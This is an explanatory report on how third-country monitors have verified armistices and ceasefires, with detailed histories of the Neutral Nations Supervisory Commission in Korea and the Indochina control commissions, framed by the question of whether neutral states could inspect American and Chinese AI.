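# Third-country monitors of armistices and ceasefires, and whether neutral states could inspect American and Chinese AI

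## What third-country monitors do and how rivals choose them

States outside a conflict send third-country monitors to check that the parties are keeping an armistice or ceasefire. A ceasefire is any agreed halt to fighting. An armistice is a formal agreement between commanders or states that suspends a war without settling it. Since 1953, third-country monitors have worked in Korea, Indochina, the Sinai desert between Egypt and Israel, Sri Lanka, the Indonesian province of Aceh, and Ukraine.

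Researchers have recently studied the history of inspection for lessons about artificial intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that even if states agreed on rules for AI, a treaty might be infeasible because compliance would be hard to check. Checking is hardest between the United States and China, and one proposal is to use inspectors from a neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore.

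Rivals struggle to agree on inspecting each other because each expects the other to cheat and suspects that the other's inspectors will spy. Giving inspectors more access eases the fear of cheating but worsens the fear of spying. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a research centre in London, describes the usual bargain, in which each party wants to inspect the others as thoroughly as it can but can expect to do so only if it accepts equally thorough inspection itself. Enemies find this bargain hard to strike. They want a high degree of certainty that the other side is complying, because even a small or accidental violation can look like the start of an attack, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep foreigners away from their bases.

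The worry about spying is reasonable even when inspectors are honest, because a team sent to count one kind of weapon will see whatever else is on the base. The main attraction of third-country monitors is that what they learn does the host less harm than what an enemy would learn, provided they keep it from the enemy. Rivals can also limit what inspectors see. Under what negotiators call managed access, the host may cover equipment or switch off certain computers during a visit. The Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, let inspectors X-ray missile canisters, with the machine set to show the type of missile but nothing sensitive about its design. Rivals who can devise enough limits of this kind may not need outsiders.

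### Monitoring, inspection, verification and attribution

Suppose two armies agree to stop firing and to keep their artillery at least ten kilometres from the line between them. On Tuesday morning, a monitor on a hill records four of one army's guns six kilometres from the line. Watching and recording what the parties do is called monitoring. On Wednesday, a team with a right of entry carries out an inspection of the depot where the army claims to keep those guns, counting the guns there and copying their serial numbers. The mission's staff then compare the monitor's log with the depot count and conclude that the army has broken the ten-kilometre rule. This judgement on whether a party has kept its commitment is called verification.

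When a shell hits a village during a ceasefire, monitors can measure the crater and report a violation. Attribution goes further and names the army that fired. A mission may have enough evidence to name the army but lack the authority to do so. According to the encyclopedia article *Ceasefire monitoring and verification*, the researcher Aly Verjee found that the mandate of the European monitoring mission in Ukraine forbade it to assign responsibility for violations.

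The terms "monitoring" and "verification" are used differently in different fields. UNIDIR and VERTIC, which write mainly about arms control, treat monitoring as the part of verification that supplies the information. *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training text from the Public International Law & Policy Group (PILPG), treats the two as separate tasks and reserves "verification" for small technical teams, normally soldiers, who check specific steps such as the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The difference can cause trouble in a negotiation, because a government that has consented to "monitoring" may not think it has agreed to let anyone judge its compliance.

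### Neutral, impartial, acceptable

People who ask for "neutral monitors" may want neutrality, impartiality or acceptability. A state is neutral if it takes no part in the conflict and belongs to neither side's alliance. Monitors are impartial if they apply the same standard to both sides, and acceptable if both parties will let them in.

A state can have one of these qualities and lack another. The United States was not neutral in the Middle East of the 1970s, yet Egypt and Israel accepted American monitoring of the Sinai. A monitor from a neutral state may still judge unfairly, or a party may refuse to admit that state's citizens to its territory.

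The parties directly control which monitors are acceptable. Some treaties let a party veto individual inspectors or everyone of a particular nationality. Impartiality is harder to secure, partly because monitors often depend on others for information. For example, the United States supplied the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s with satellite photographs and the use of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. UNIDIR and VERTIC cite this case and caution that an international body may compromise its impartiality if it comes to rely on one or a few countries in this way. A small neutral state without its own satellites would face the same difficulty, however honest its inspectors were.

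### Three ways to choose monitors

The monitor of a peace agreement can be the United Nations, a regional organisation, an ad hoc group of states, a single state, the former belligerents, or a mixture of these. Rivals that turn to third states have three main ways of choosing them.

Rivals can agree on one or more states that both regard as neutral. The monitors then owe their position equally to both parties, and neither party can easily dismiss them as the other's agents. But this method works only if at least one state is acceptable to both sides, and a state that was acceptable at the start may not remain so if it changes its policy or joins an alliance.

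Rivals can also form a nominated panel, in which each side chooses some of the member states. Each side only has to tolerate the other's choices, so they do not have to agree that any one country is neutral. The two sides in Korea set up a commission of four nations this way. The dispute may continue inside the panel, however, because members chosen by one side can block a finding against it unless the rules provide for a majority or a casting vote. The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons at the end of the Cold War, used a related approach. They developed a practice of including at least one NATO country and one former Warsaw Pact country in every inspection team, which balanced the teams without requiring a neutral country.

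The last method is to choose one power, not necessarily neutral, that both sides trust to report honestly. It helps if each side would suffer consequences for deceiving it. A large state can also bring aircraft and sensors that most neutral countries do not own, as the United States did in the Sinai. It is hard to see who could do this between the United States and China, since few governments have enough influence with both.

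Third-country monitors sometimes work alongside the parties' own monitoring bodies instead of replacing them. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP 2026) describes an arrangement in which third-party experts advise a joint military commission made up of the two sides. It cites Korea, where the neutral commission existed beside a Military Armistice Commission, and the peace process in Bangsamoro in the southern Philippines, where a national monitoring mechanism worked alongside a separate international oversight body. GCSP calls the Korean commission independent and impartial, which describes the role the armistice gave it. Whether its members could fill that role depended partly on how the two sides had chosen them.

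### Consent

None of these methods gives monitors power over the host. They can enter and stay only as long as the government or armed group that controls the territory allows it. The main exception is a decision of the UN Security Council, which can oblige a state to cooperate, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision. The UN General Assembly can send a fact-finding mission, but it cannot oblige states to cooperate with it.

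A host can also give or withhold consent at several stages of an inspection. Before a visit, it can normally object to individual inspectors. During the visit, it provides transport and escorts, and can be more or less helpful with both. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a state could refuse a short-notice "challenge" inspection, which another party requests because it suspects a violation. It had two hours to refuse after learning which site the inspectors wanted to see, and had to give reasonable assurances that the site held no weapons covered by the treaty. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly over one another with cameras, but the country being observed may insist on supplying the aircraft. Even a state with no right of refusal can delay by disputing the wording of the request or handling the paperwork slowly. The main restraint is that obstruction arouses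 suspicion, and other parties may treat a refusal as an admission of a violation.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (2004), a background paper for mediators, concludes that a few monitors can help to keep a ceasefire when the parties really want one, but that even a great many monitors and troops may fail when they do not. Monitors are useful even between willing parties, because many are willing only if the other side is keeping the agreement too, and monitors can tell them whether it is. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that monitoring lets an honest party prove its honesty, and that a party tempted to cheat cannot be sure of escaping notice, even if the monitors are far from seeing everything. Neither effect helps much against a government that does not care about being caught. A cheating party might also admit monitors only to places where nothing is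 wrong, then claim that they had found it compliant.

### How often rivals have relied on outsiders

Third countries have rarely done the inspecting in arms control between two states. The best available count uses a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorted 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who does the inspecting. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95%) were party-on-party, meaning that each side's own nationals inspected the other side.

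Deep mistrust does not by itself rule out rivals inspecting each other, even at a weapons factory. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

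Of the 38 mechanisms in multilateral agreements, 53% relied on the parties to monitor each other, 26% used a body the treaty had created, and 21% used an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors offer two reasons why these agreements differ from bilateral ones. A central inspectorate saves the effort of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Two states do not have that coordination problem, so the case for outside monitors in an agreement between only Washington and Beijing rests almost entirely on credibility.

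Some support for that case comes from Chennery and colleagues, who found that institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data (69%), although they accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms. Perhaps states prefer an outsider when a visit implies an accusation. But the sample is small, and the challenge inspections cluster in multilateral agreements, where institutions are more common anyway. Institutional inspectors also tended to have access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors tended to examine particular items in depth.

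In several of the most thorough systems in the database, the parties inspected each other. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored treaties from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear treaties took the top three places: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). They attribute this to political symmetry, since both sides were equally motivated and equally able to demand strict checks. The ranking depends partly on the chosen weights, which favour treaties with many mechanisms.

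The 95% also needs care because it is a share of mechanisms. A treaty with several kinds of inspection is counted several times, so a few elaborate treaties may account for much of the figure. Some rivals may also have rejected each other's inspectors and either signed nothing or relied on satellites, and those cases add no inspections to the total. The write-ups differ on how many agreements the 99 mechanisms come from. Chennery and colleagues give 31, as do Wan and colleagues, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. None of them explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms and match in the two write-ups that report them. All three write-ups came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so the figures are preliminary.

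The larger limitation is that the database's subject excludes most ceasefires. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes it as a collection of arms control and disarmament agreements since 1817, and a ceasefire can stop the fighting without limiting anyone's weapons. The current version holds 128 agreements, according to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), so the 99 mechanisms come from about a quarter of the collection. Ceasefires are far more numerous. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,202 in civil conflicts alone between 1989 and 2020, though that total includes one-sided and purely verbal ceasefires. PA-X, a database of peace agreements, puts ceasefires in their own category, along with agreements that only arrange ceasefire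 monitoring.

The Uppsala figures cover states that negotiated limits on weapons, usually while at peace with each other. They don't include a rate for armies that have just stopped fighting, and the earliest mechanism in the count dates from 1959, six years after the Korean armistice.

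## Korea from 1953: a commission of four nations chosen by the two sides

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea, and stopped with an armistice on 27 July 1953. South Korea and the UN Command, an American-led force with troops from sixteen countries, fought the North Korean army and the Chinese People's Volunteers, as China called the troops it had sent. The armistice barred both sides from bringing reinforcements into Korea. The two sides assigned a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), with members from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, to check this. Its inspections lasted less than three years, but the commission still exists, with about ten permanent officers.

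### Bargaining over inspection

Armistice talks began in July 1951, and the negotiators spent much of the following winter arguing about how much inspectors should see. Korean War Online's *The Package Proposal*, a chapter from the US Army's history of the talks, describes the bargaining. The UN Command wanted reconnaissance flights, a ban on building or repairing military airfields, and a fixed list of ports of entry for troops and supplies, twelve in the North and ten in the South. The Chinese negotiator, General Hsieh, rejected limits on airfields as interference in internal affairs. But he was willing to have neutral inspectors behind the lines because he thought they would keep foreign interference out.

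The UN Command gave up most of its demands. In late December it offered to drop the flights if the northern side accepted the airfield ban. Hsieh welcomed the offer but still refused the ban. The negotiators settled on five ports for each side. They agreed that each side could rotate 35,000 soldiers a month, after the UN Command had proposed 75,000 and the northern side 5,000.

Fear of spying reduced access further. The UN commander, General Matthew Ridgway, worried that the northern side would use the inspection teams to study classified American equipment. In March 1952 his negotiators accepted five ports instead of six on condition that the northern side gave up detailed inspection of equipment. The final text let inspectors count weapons but not examine secret designs.

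American leaders tolerated weak controls partly because they came to depend more on the threat of a larger war than on control of conditions inside Korea. The UN side planned to declare, as soon as the armistice took effect, that a violation could bring such a war. Ridgway doubted that the threat would work.

### Four "neutral" nations

The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia (*Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand*, 1953, "The World and Japan" Database). The agreement defines neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not taken part in the fighting in Korea.

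A state could pass this test while belonging to one side's alliance or helping one side in other ways. Sweden sent a 160-member medical team to Busan in September 1950, according to the United Nations Command, and ran a hospital there until 1957. *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (Hays and Polišenská, 2018), a volume of conference papers from Prague, includes an account of the surgical hospital that Czechoslovakia sent to the North in 1952.

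Poland and Czechoslovakia were also communist states in the Soviet bloc. Prokop Tomek, a contributor to Hays and Polišenská's volume, writes that the Czechoslovak government's main aim was to help secure North Korean and Chinese interests. The Czechoslovak delegation's equipment included five light machine guns and 600 hand grenades.

### What the commission had to check

Paragraph 13(c) of the armistice let each side bring in soldiers only to replace those leaving, man for man. Under paragraph 13(d), each side could replace aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition only piece for piece, with items of the same type and effectiveness. An army could therefore maintain its strength but not modernise. All these troops and weapons had to pass through the ten ports of entry, and each side had to report them to the commission.

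The commission had twenty inspection teams. Ten worked permanently at the ports. The other ten were mobile teams based near Panmunjom, the site of the armistice talks, and their job was to investigate reported violations elsewhere in Korea. They did not cover the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide between the armies, where the two sides had their own joint teams. Either side could request an investigation by a mobile team, and the commission was supposed to carry it out without delay.

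Every team had at least four officers, half from the countries nominated by one side and half from those nominated by the other. The armies split the cost equally and supplied drivers, interpreters and communications in their own territory. Sweden and Switzerland relied on this support, with Sweden sending 75 people and Switzerland 96. Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 each because they wanted to run their own supplies and communications.

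The rules had no way to break a tie. If a team suspected that a crate at a port held a forbidden aircraft, both halves of the team had to agree on a report, because an individual officer's report counted only as information. The four commission members, again split evenly between the two sides' nominees, then evaluated the team's report. They had no independent chair or casting vote, whereas the commissions set up in Indochina a year later had a third, non-aligned member.

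The evaluation went to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. Only this body could formally determine that a violation had occurred, and it had to wait for the neutral commission's evaluation before taking final action. An official finding therefore required the two sides or their nominees to agree three times. Either pair of neutral members could also block the neutral commission by not attending, since it could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present.

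### Inspections in the North

The commission first met on 1 August 1953. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, describes its first years in detail. He relies largely on the writings of Swedish and Swiss officers, so his account of the inspections mainly reflects their view.

Of the five northern ports, only the railway station at Manpo and the port of Sinuiju had even limited traffic. The teams had to announce an inspection two hours in advance. They could compare a cargo with the North Korean authorities' declaration but could not see the original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declaration exactly. This was weak evidence of compliance, because the same authorities had written the declaration and knew when the inspectors were coming.

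Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described a visit to Sinuiju in November 1953. A party of about thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers, saw many boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at a second. A Swedish delegate told the commission that its teams in the North had "seen and heard nothing".

More access to the ports would not have been enough, since smugglers could bring weapons in by other routes. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, later wrote of strong evidence that North Korea had brought in military aircraft elsewhere. He had worked for one of the parties, and Jonsson does not set out the evidence. But Grafström thought the commission could not stop either side from importing weapons. He estimated that effective control would need at least a hundred or so inspection sites instead of five. The UN Command had originally demanded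 twelve ports in the North, far fewer than that.

The mobile teams could have covered the gaps between the ports, but only four of the ten went into action in 1953. The armies later accepted a Swiss proposal to reduce the number of mobile teams to six.

### The Uiju airfield inquiry

On 12 October 1953, the UN Command asked for a mobile team to inspect the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. It had intelligence that after the armistice North Korea had brought in jet fighters hidden in transport containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how this could have been done and at first refused to send a team. They argued that a side could reject an inspection, although the armistice gave no such right.

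Records in Prague explain some of this behaviour. Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, reports in Hays and Polišenská's volume that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates held about a hundred secret meetings with Chinese and North Korean officers between August 1953 and June 1954. He found records of about fifty. Typically, a Chinese officer told the delegates what line to take at the commission's next session. At the meeting on 12 October, the officer Bi Ti Lun told them to dispute the need for an inspection and to delay the team while the northern side prepared.

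The team reached Uiju on the afternoon of 14 October. It inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers with aircraft inside. But there were fighter planes at the base, so the inspectors needed to know whether they had arrived before or after the armistice. The Swiss member asked to see the flight log, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report saying that the planes had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, and the commission sent no report.

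The inquiry didn't establish whether North Korea had broken the rule. It does show how a host could let inspectors in and still prevent a finding, by gaining two days and withholding one document. Five days after the visit, a Czechoslovak delegate complained to his Chinese and North Korean colleagues that they had wasted the two days, when they could have cleared the airfield of everything but the bombed-out planes.

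Smetánka concludes that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates were in effect under Chinese command. The evidence for this is strong, since it comes from the delegates' own secret minutes. He also rejects the suggestion that the Swedes and Swiss defended American interests in a similar way. The Prague files are less useful on that question, because they might not record what Swedish and Swiss members told American officers in private.

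### Restrictions in the South

The UN Command reported large movements of troops and weapons, and teams in the South had much more to inspect than those in the North. But Grafström complained in November 1953 that the UN Command handled its weapons reports carelessly, which made the figures hard to evaluate. In August 1953 the northern side had asked for an investigation of three prison camps, where it accused the UN Command of obstructing a North Korean Red Cross delegation. That inquiry ended without a joint report because the four members could not agree on the result.

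The larger dispute was over unequal access. According to a Swiss government report that Smetánka cites, Polish and Czechoslovak members demanded inspections in the South that went beyond the armistice terms. The Swedes and Swiss agreed for the sake of thorough control, but when they asked for similar access in the North, the Poles and Czechoslovaks refused. In one secret meeting, the northern side defended the difference by arguing that it was importing industrial plants connected with national defence, while the Americans were sending consumer goods to the South and could safely show the paperwork.

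From April 1954, teams in the South faced restrictions like those in the North. They could no longer see original documents, and they had to apply in advance to inspect arriving and departing troops. This made the treatment of the two sides more equal, but in both halves of Korea the commission now depended on what the armies chose to tell it.

The South Korean government, which had not signed the armistice, was openly hostile to the Polish and Czechoslovak members, whom the northern side had nominated. Around New Year 1955, its chief of police urged them to leave because he could not guarantee their safety.

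### Why Sweden and Switzerland stayed

On 15 April 1954, the Swedish and Swiss governments warned that they might end their participation. A week later, a Chinese officer told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates to stop obstructing inspections and to give the Swedes and Swiss no excuse to complain. In August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met the delegates in Beijing and told them to keep the commission busy and improve relations with their Swedish and Swiss colleagues. If the commission collapsed, he wanted the Americans to take the blame. The four delegations produced their first joint report on troops and weapons the next month.

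The threat to leave improved the tone of the meetings more than it improved the inspections. The Chinese officers had wanted friendlier relations without appearing to have changed their position, and the commission still depended on the armies for information. In December 1954, Sweden complained at the UN that it could not keep staffing a mission that was unable to do its work.

By then the United States wanted the commission to end and was pressing Sweden and Switzerland to withdraw. Both thought the inspections were useless but refused, because leaving on American terms would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. A neutral government that joins such a mission may struggle to leave without appearing to take a side.

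### The end of inspections in 1956 and 1957

On 31 May 1956, the UN Command announced that it was suspending the provisions under which the commission worked in South Korea. Its senior officer on the Military Armistice Commission, General Robert Gard, ordered the inspection teams out of Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan, the three southern ports where they remained. The commission agreed to withdraw them and its three port teams in the North, and all were back at Panmunjom by 12 June. The Swiss delegation shrank from 96 people to 14.

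Gard accused North Korea of illegal rearmament, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members of blocking inspections. He pointed out that the UN Command had submitted 1,969 reports on combat material and the northern side only 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The period these figures cover is uncertain, because Jonsson's account of them misdates the start of the armistice to June 1955. The difference in the number of reports is suspicious but does not prove smuggling, since a side that imported fewer weapons would also file fewer reports. Gard also claimed that the UN Command had cooperated fully with inspections, but did not mention the restrictions it had imposed since 1954.

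In August the UN Command defended the suspension to the United Nations on legal grounds, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Command compared the armistice to a contract and called the suspension a "remedial step" against a party that had failed to keep its terms, to last as long as the northern side remained in default. In April China had proposed discussing the commission's future together with Korean unification and the withdrawal of foreign troops, but the UN Command saw this as a way to close off talks on the commission itself.

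North Korea denied bringing in weapons from abroad, accused the UN Command of breaking the armistice and demanded that the Command withdraw its announcement. It was willing to remove the port teams temporarily, as Sweden had suggested, but wanted the commission to continue. Jonsson argues that the suspension itself broke the agreement, because any amendment needed the consent of both sides.

On 21 June 1957, the UN Command also suspended paragraph 13(d), the limit on new weapons. It promised to observe the rule again once the military balance was restored and the northern side had shown that it intended to comply. The northern side called the decision invalid and accused the United States of turning South Korea into a base for nuclear weapons.

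There is good evidence that Washington wanted to be free to rearm as well as to respond to northern violations. In January 1955, sixteen months before the inspections ended, the UN commander had proposed abolishing the commission and cancelling paragraphs 13(c) and 13(d). He was prepared for the United States to act without the other countries that had fought in Korea. In May 1957, five weeks before the second suspension, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, whom Jonsson cites, argues that Washington ended the inspections to prepare for weapons such as guided missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

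American officials had trouble proving northern violations well enough to justify cancelling 13(d), according to Jonsson. But the Swedes and Swiss also complained about the inspections, so the Americans had not invented the problem. The weapons rule allowed only replacements of the same type, which put the UN Command at a greater disadvantage if the other side was secretly modernising. The American scholar Fred Charles Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, called the commission "worse than useless" because it could not stop a northern build-up but held back the American response. Washington had reason to end the arrangement both because the inspections did not work and because it wanted better weapons.

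### A commission without inspections

The 1957 suspension divided the commission again. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted to condemn it as a breach of the armistice, but the Swedes and Swiss argued that the question was outside the commission's mandate, and the members reached no agreement. From then on the commission mainly evaluated the armies' reports on troops entering and leaving Korea, and after 1958 it only forwarded the UN Command's reports.

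Both sides still valued the commission. A Swedish officer reported in 1958 that northern officers had privately called it the only obstacle to another war. South Korea became friendlier once the commission no longer prevented its side from rearming, and President Syngman Rhee praised the Swedish and Swiss work in 1959.

Jonsson takes these opinions as evidence that the commission helped keep the peace even without inspections. Its presence showed that the armistice was still in force, and an attacker would have had to consider the neutral officers stationed where fighting would begin. The Better Evidence Project's *Preventing Renewed Interstate Conflict On The Korean Peninsula*, a case note from George Mason University, rates the impact of the commission and the joint armistice body as limited but credits them with helping to contain the conflict. Ban (2020), in *Making Neutrality Credibly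 Work*, also thinks the commission made Korea more stable, but argues that its one-sided structure and dependence on the UN Command weakened the Swedes and Swiss over time.

It is hard to tell how much the commission contributed to the peace. The opinions Jonsson cites come mostly from reports by its own Swedish members, and officers on either side may have been flattering their visitors. The United States also signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and kept troops there, which gave the North a stronger reason not to attack. The armistice held after the inspections ended, so it did not depend on verifying the limits on weapons. The commission plausibly still had a modest effect, because Panmunjom gave the two sides a place to talk.

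North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968 and held 82 of its crew for eleven months. In Hays and Polišenská's volume, the historian Margaret Gnoinska writes that Washington hoped the commission would mediate, but North Korea insisted on direct talks. The head of the Polish delegation apparently helped set up those talks through a back channel.

The commission's survival is weaker evidence that it was useful. Gnoinska explains that neither side wanted to be blamed for abolishing it, and abolition would have meant amending the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak delegations also had their own reason to stay, because they gave the Soviet bloc information about North Korea that it could not easily get elsewhere. A Czechoslovak directive of 1974 included intelligence among the delegation's tasks. In the 1950s, American officials had accused both delegations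 of spying, and the directive shows that their suspicion was reasonable, though it cannot prove the charge.

### When the members changed sides

North Korea had accepted Poland and Czechoslovakia because they were communist allies. After communism fell in both countries, it no longer wanted them on the commission. In 1992 it asked them to stop sending new heads of delegation, and they refused. When Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, North Korea would not accept the Czech Republic as the successor on the commission, and the Czech delegation left that April.

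North Korea forced the Polish delegation out of Panmunjom in 1995. Jonsson dates its departure to 4 March, while Stanislaw Pawlak, a former member of the delegation writing in Hays and Polišenská's volume, puts it in June. In May 1995, North Korea barred the Swedes and Swiss from entering its half of the Joint Security Area without special permission. It was also dismantling other parts of the armistice system. It had stopped attending full meetings of the Military Armistice Commission in 1991, after a South Korean general became the UN Command's senior member, and China withdrew its mission in 1994.

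Poland has kept its seat on the commission. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*, two Polish officers join the commission for short periods about twice a year, while Sweden and Switzerland each keep five officers in Korea. Under the equal-numbers rule, the Swedish and Swiss members cannot take formal action unless a member nominated by the northern side is present. During these visits, Poland can nominally fill that place, although North Korea no longer regards it as its representative.

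The commission now inspects more than it did during most of the Cold War, but only in the South. It visits military units, observes major exercises and investigates incidents. The Swiss Armed Forces (2023) also list inspections of guard posts and weapon positions. The commission is in continuous contact with the UN Command and the American and South Korean forces, but the Swedish Armed Forces report that it currently has no contact with the northern side. In February 2026, its representatives attended a UN Command briefing that covered the coming American–South Korean exercise, Freedom Shield (Culley, 2026, *United Nations Command Hosts February Ambassador Roundtable in Seoul*).

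This work can still show whether the southern side is following the armistice. But a commission that works with only one army cannot compare the two armies' conduct, and North Korea has little reason to accept its findings. General Urs Gerber, the head of the Swiss delegation, told The Korea Times (2015) that he had never felt threatened by North Korean soldiers thirty metres away, because the commission was impartial and independent. His officers may well be impartial, but North Korea had restricted their access twenty years earlier.

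Sweden's entry into NATO in March 2024 has made the commission look more one-sided. Poland and the Czech Republic had joined in 1999, so three of the four original seats, counting the Czech Republic as Czechoslovakia's successor, are now held by allies of the United States. Only Switzerland remains outside military alliances. Sweden still meets the armistice's definition of neutrality, which requires only that a country's combat forces did not take part in the Korean War. The commission lost access to the North decades before Sweden joined NATO, but Sweden's membership would give North Korea or China another objection if anyone tried to restore inspections on both sides.

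The armistice, which was expected to give way to a political settlement, listed the four states by name and had no procedure for replacing one that changed its alliances. North Korea could not lawfully name a replacement without the UN Command's agreement, but it could make its former allies leave.

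## Indochina, 1954 to 1975: adding a neutral chair and changing the voting rule

In July 1954, a year after the Korean armistice, a conference in Geneva arranged an end to France's war in Indochina. France had been fighting the Viet Minh, a communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence, and had just lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu. The conference produced separate ceasefire agreements for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each with its own International Commission for Supervision and Control. India chaired all three, and the other members were Canada, from the Western alliance, and Poland, from the communist bloc.

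As a neutral chair, India could break the kind of tie that had blocked findings in Korea. Brosnan (1975), in *The International Control Commission for Vietnam*, calls the commission's membership the most significant difference between the two sides at Geneva. China suggested Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*. The Canadian government neither expected nor wanted the invitation. Brendan Kelly writes in his introduction to *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023), a book of Canadian diplomats' recollections, that Canada had 267 foreign service officers and that one of them had to search in Paris for a good map of Indochina.

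### What the Vietnam commission could inspect

Vietnam was the hardest of the three cases. French and Viet Minh commanders agreed that within 300 days the Viet Minh's army would move north of a line near the 17th parallel and French forces would move south of it. The division was to be temporary, because the Geneva settlement called for elections in July 1956 to reunify the country.

As in Korea, each side could replace weapons only piece for piece and through listed points of entry. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954, The World and Japan Database) names seven such points in each zone, two more than in each half of Korea, and assigns a permanent inspection team to each.

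On paper, the inspectors had broad rights. The commission could start an investigation on its own initiative, and local authorities had to provide documents and summon witnesses. Its mobile teams could move freely along Vietnam's borders, the demarcation line and the demilitarised zone, but they needed the consent of the army in control to go anywhere else.

### Majority and unanimity

Under Article 41, the commission normally adopted its recommendations by majority vote, and the chair's vote was decisive if the votes were divided. When all three members voted yes or no, there was always a majority, so the chair's extra power mattered only in unusual cases, such as an abstention. Article 42 required unanimous decisions on two kinds of breach that might restart the war: one side's forces refusing to make the agreed withdrawals, or violating the other side's zone, territorial waters or airspace.

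Suppose the southern army imports a new fighter aircraft that does not replace an old one, then flies it over the North. India and Poland vote that both acts were violations, and Canada disagrees. The majority rule applies to the import, so the commission finds a violation by two votes to one and can recommend that the army send the aircraft back. But a decision on the flight must be unanimous because it concerns a violation of the North's airspace, so Canada's vote blocks it.

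Canada could not keep the flight out of the commission's reports, however. When the commission was not unanimous, Article 43 required it to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the members of the Geneva Conference. One member could therefore prevent a formal decision on the most dangerous violations, but the other two could still tell the conference which side was to blame. The treaty was less strict than some accounts of it. Time's *Terms of Surrender*, an article on the settlement, described the unanimity rule as a veto, and Kelly writes that the commission needed unanimity for all its major decisions.

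The commission had no power to enforce anything. If a party rejected a recommendation, the commission could only inform the conference.

### The ceasefire loses a signatory

The Vietnam commission worked reasonably well in its first year, when the French and the Viet Minh both wanted the French to leave. It helped the two sides exchange prisoners and transfer Hanoi and the port of Haiphong to Viet Minh control. About 800,000 civilians, most of them Catholics, moved from North to South under a clause that let people choose which zone to live in.

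James Taylor, who arrived in Hanoi as a young Canadian diplomat in July 1955, recalls in Lansdowne and colleagues' book that the northern authorities had put enormous obstacles in the way of people trying to leave. He and his colleagues estimated that at least 1.5 million would have gone south if the North had let them move freely. They could do little to check this, because civilian members of the commission could not leave Hanoi without permission.

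In the South, Taylor could travel freely, but this did not always help him establish the facts. The North filed thousands of complaints that the southern authorities were arresting people who had supported the Viet Minh. The commission passed these on, but if the authorities replied that a prisoner was in jail for arson, the commission had no way to pursue the matter. The mobile teams never got permission to operate as planned, according to Legion Magazine.

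The commission then lost one of the parties to the agreement when France dissolved its military command in Indochina in the spring of 1956. The South Vietnamese government had not signed the ceasefire and refused to take over France's legal obligations, though it offered practical cooperation. It also opposed the elections, which never took place. The negotiators had designed the mission to supervise a short transition, but it now had no obvious end.

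The Laos commission stopped work in 1958, partly because the country's new prime minister did not want it there. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, believed that India could not force it on an unwilling host, according to Gadkar-Wilcox's *Laos, North Vietnam, and the Credibility of Nehru's Leadership in Asia, 1954-1962*. In 1959, while the commission was inactive, North Vietnam began building the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of routes that carried soldiers and weapons to South Vietnam, mostly through Laos. The commission did not resume work until 1961.

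### The special report of 1962

North Vietnam also began a major campaign of armed insurrection in the South in 1959. In June 1961, the Vietnam commission decided that it had the authority and duty to investigate complaints about such activities, according to a paper attached to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). It produced its findings almost a year later.

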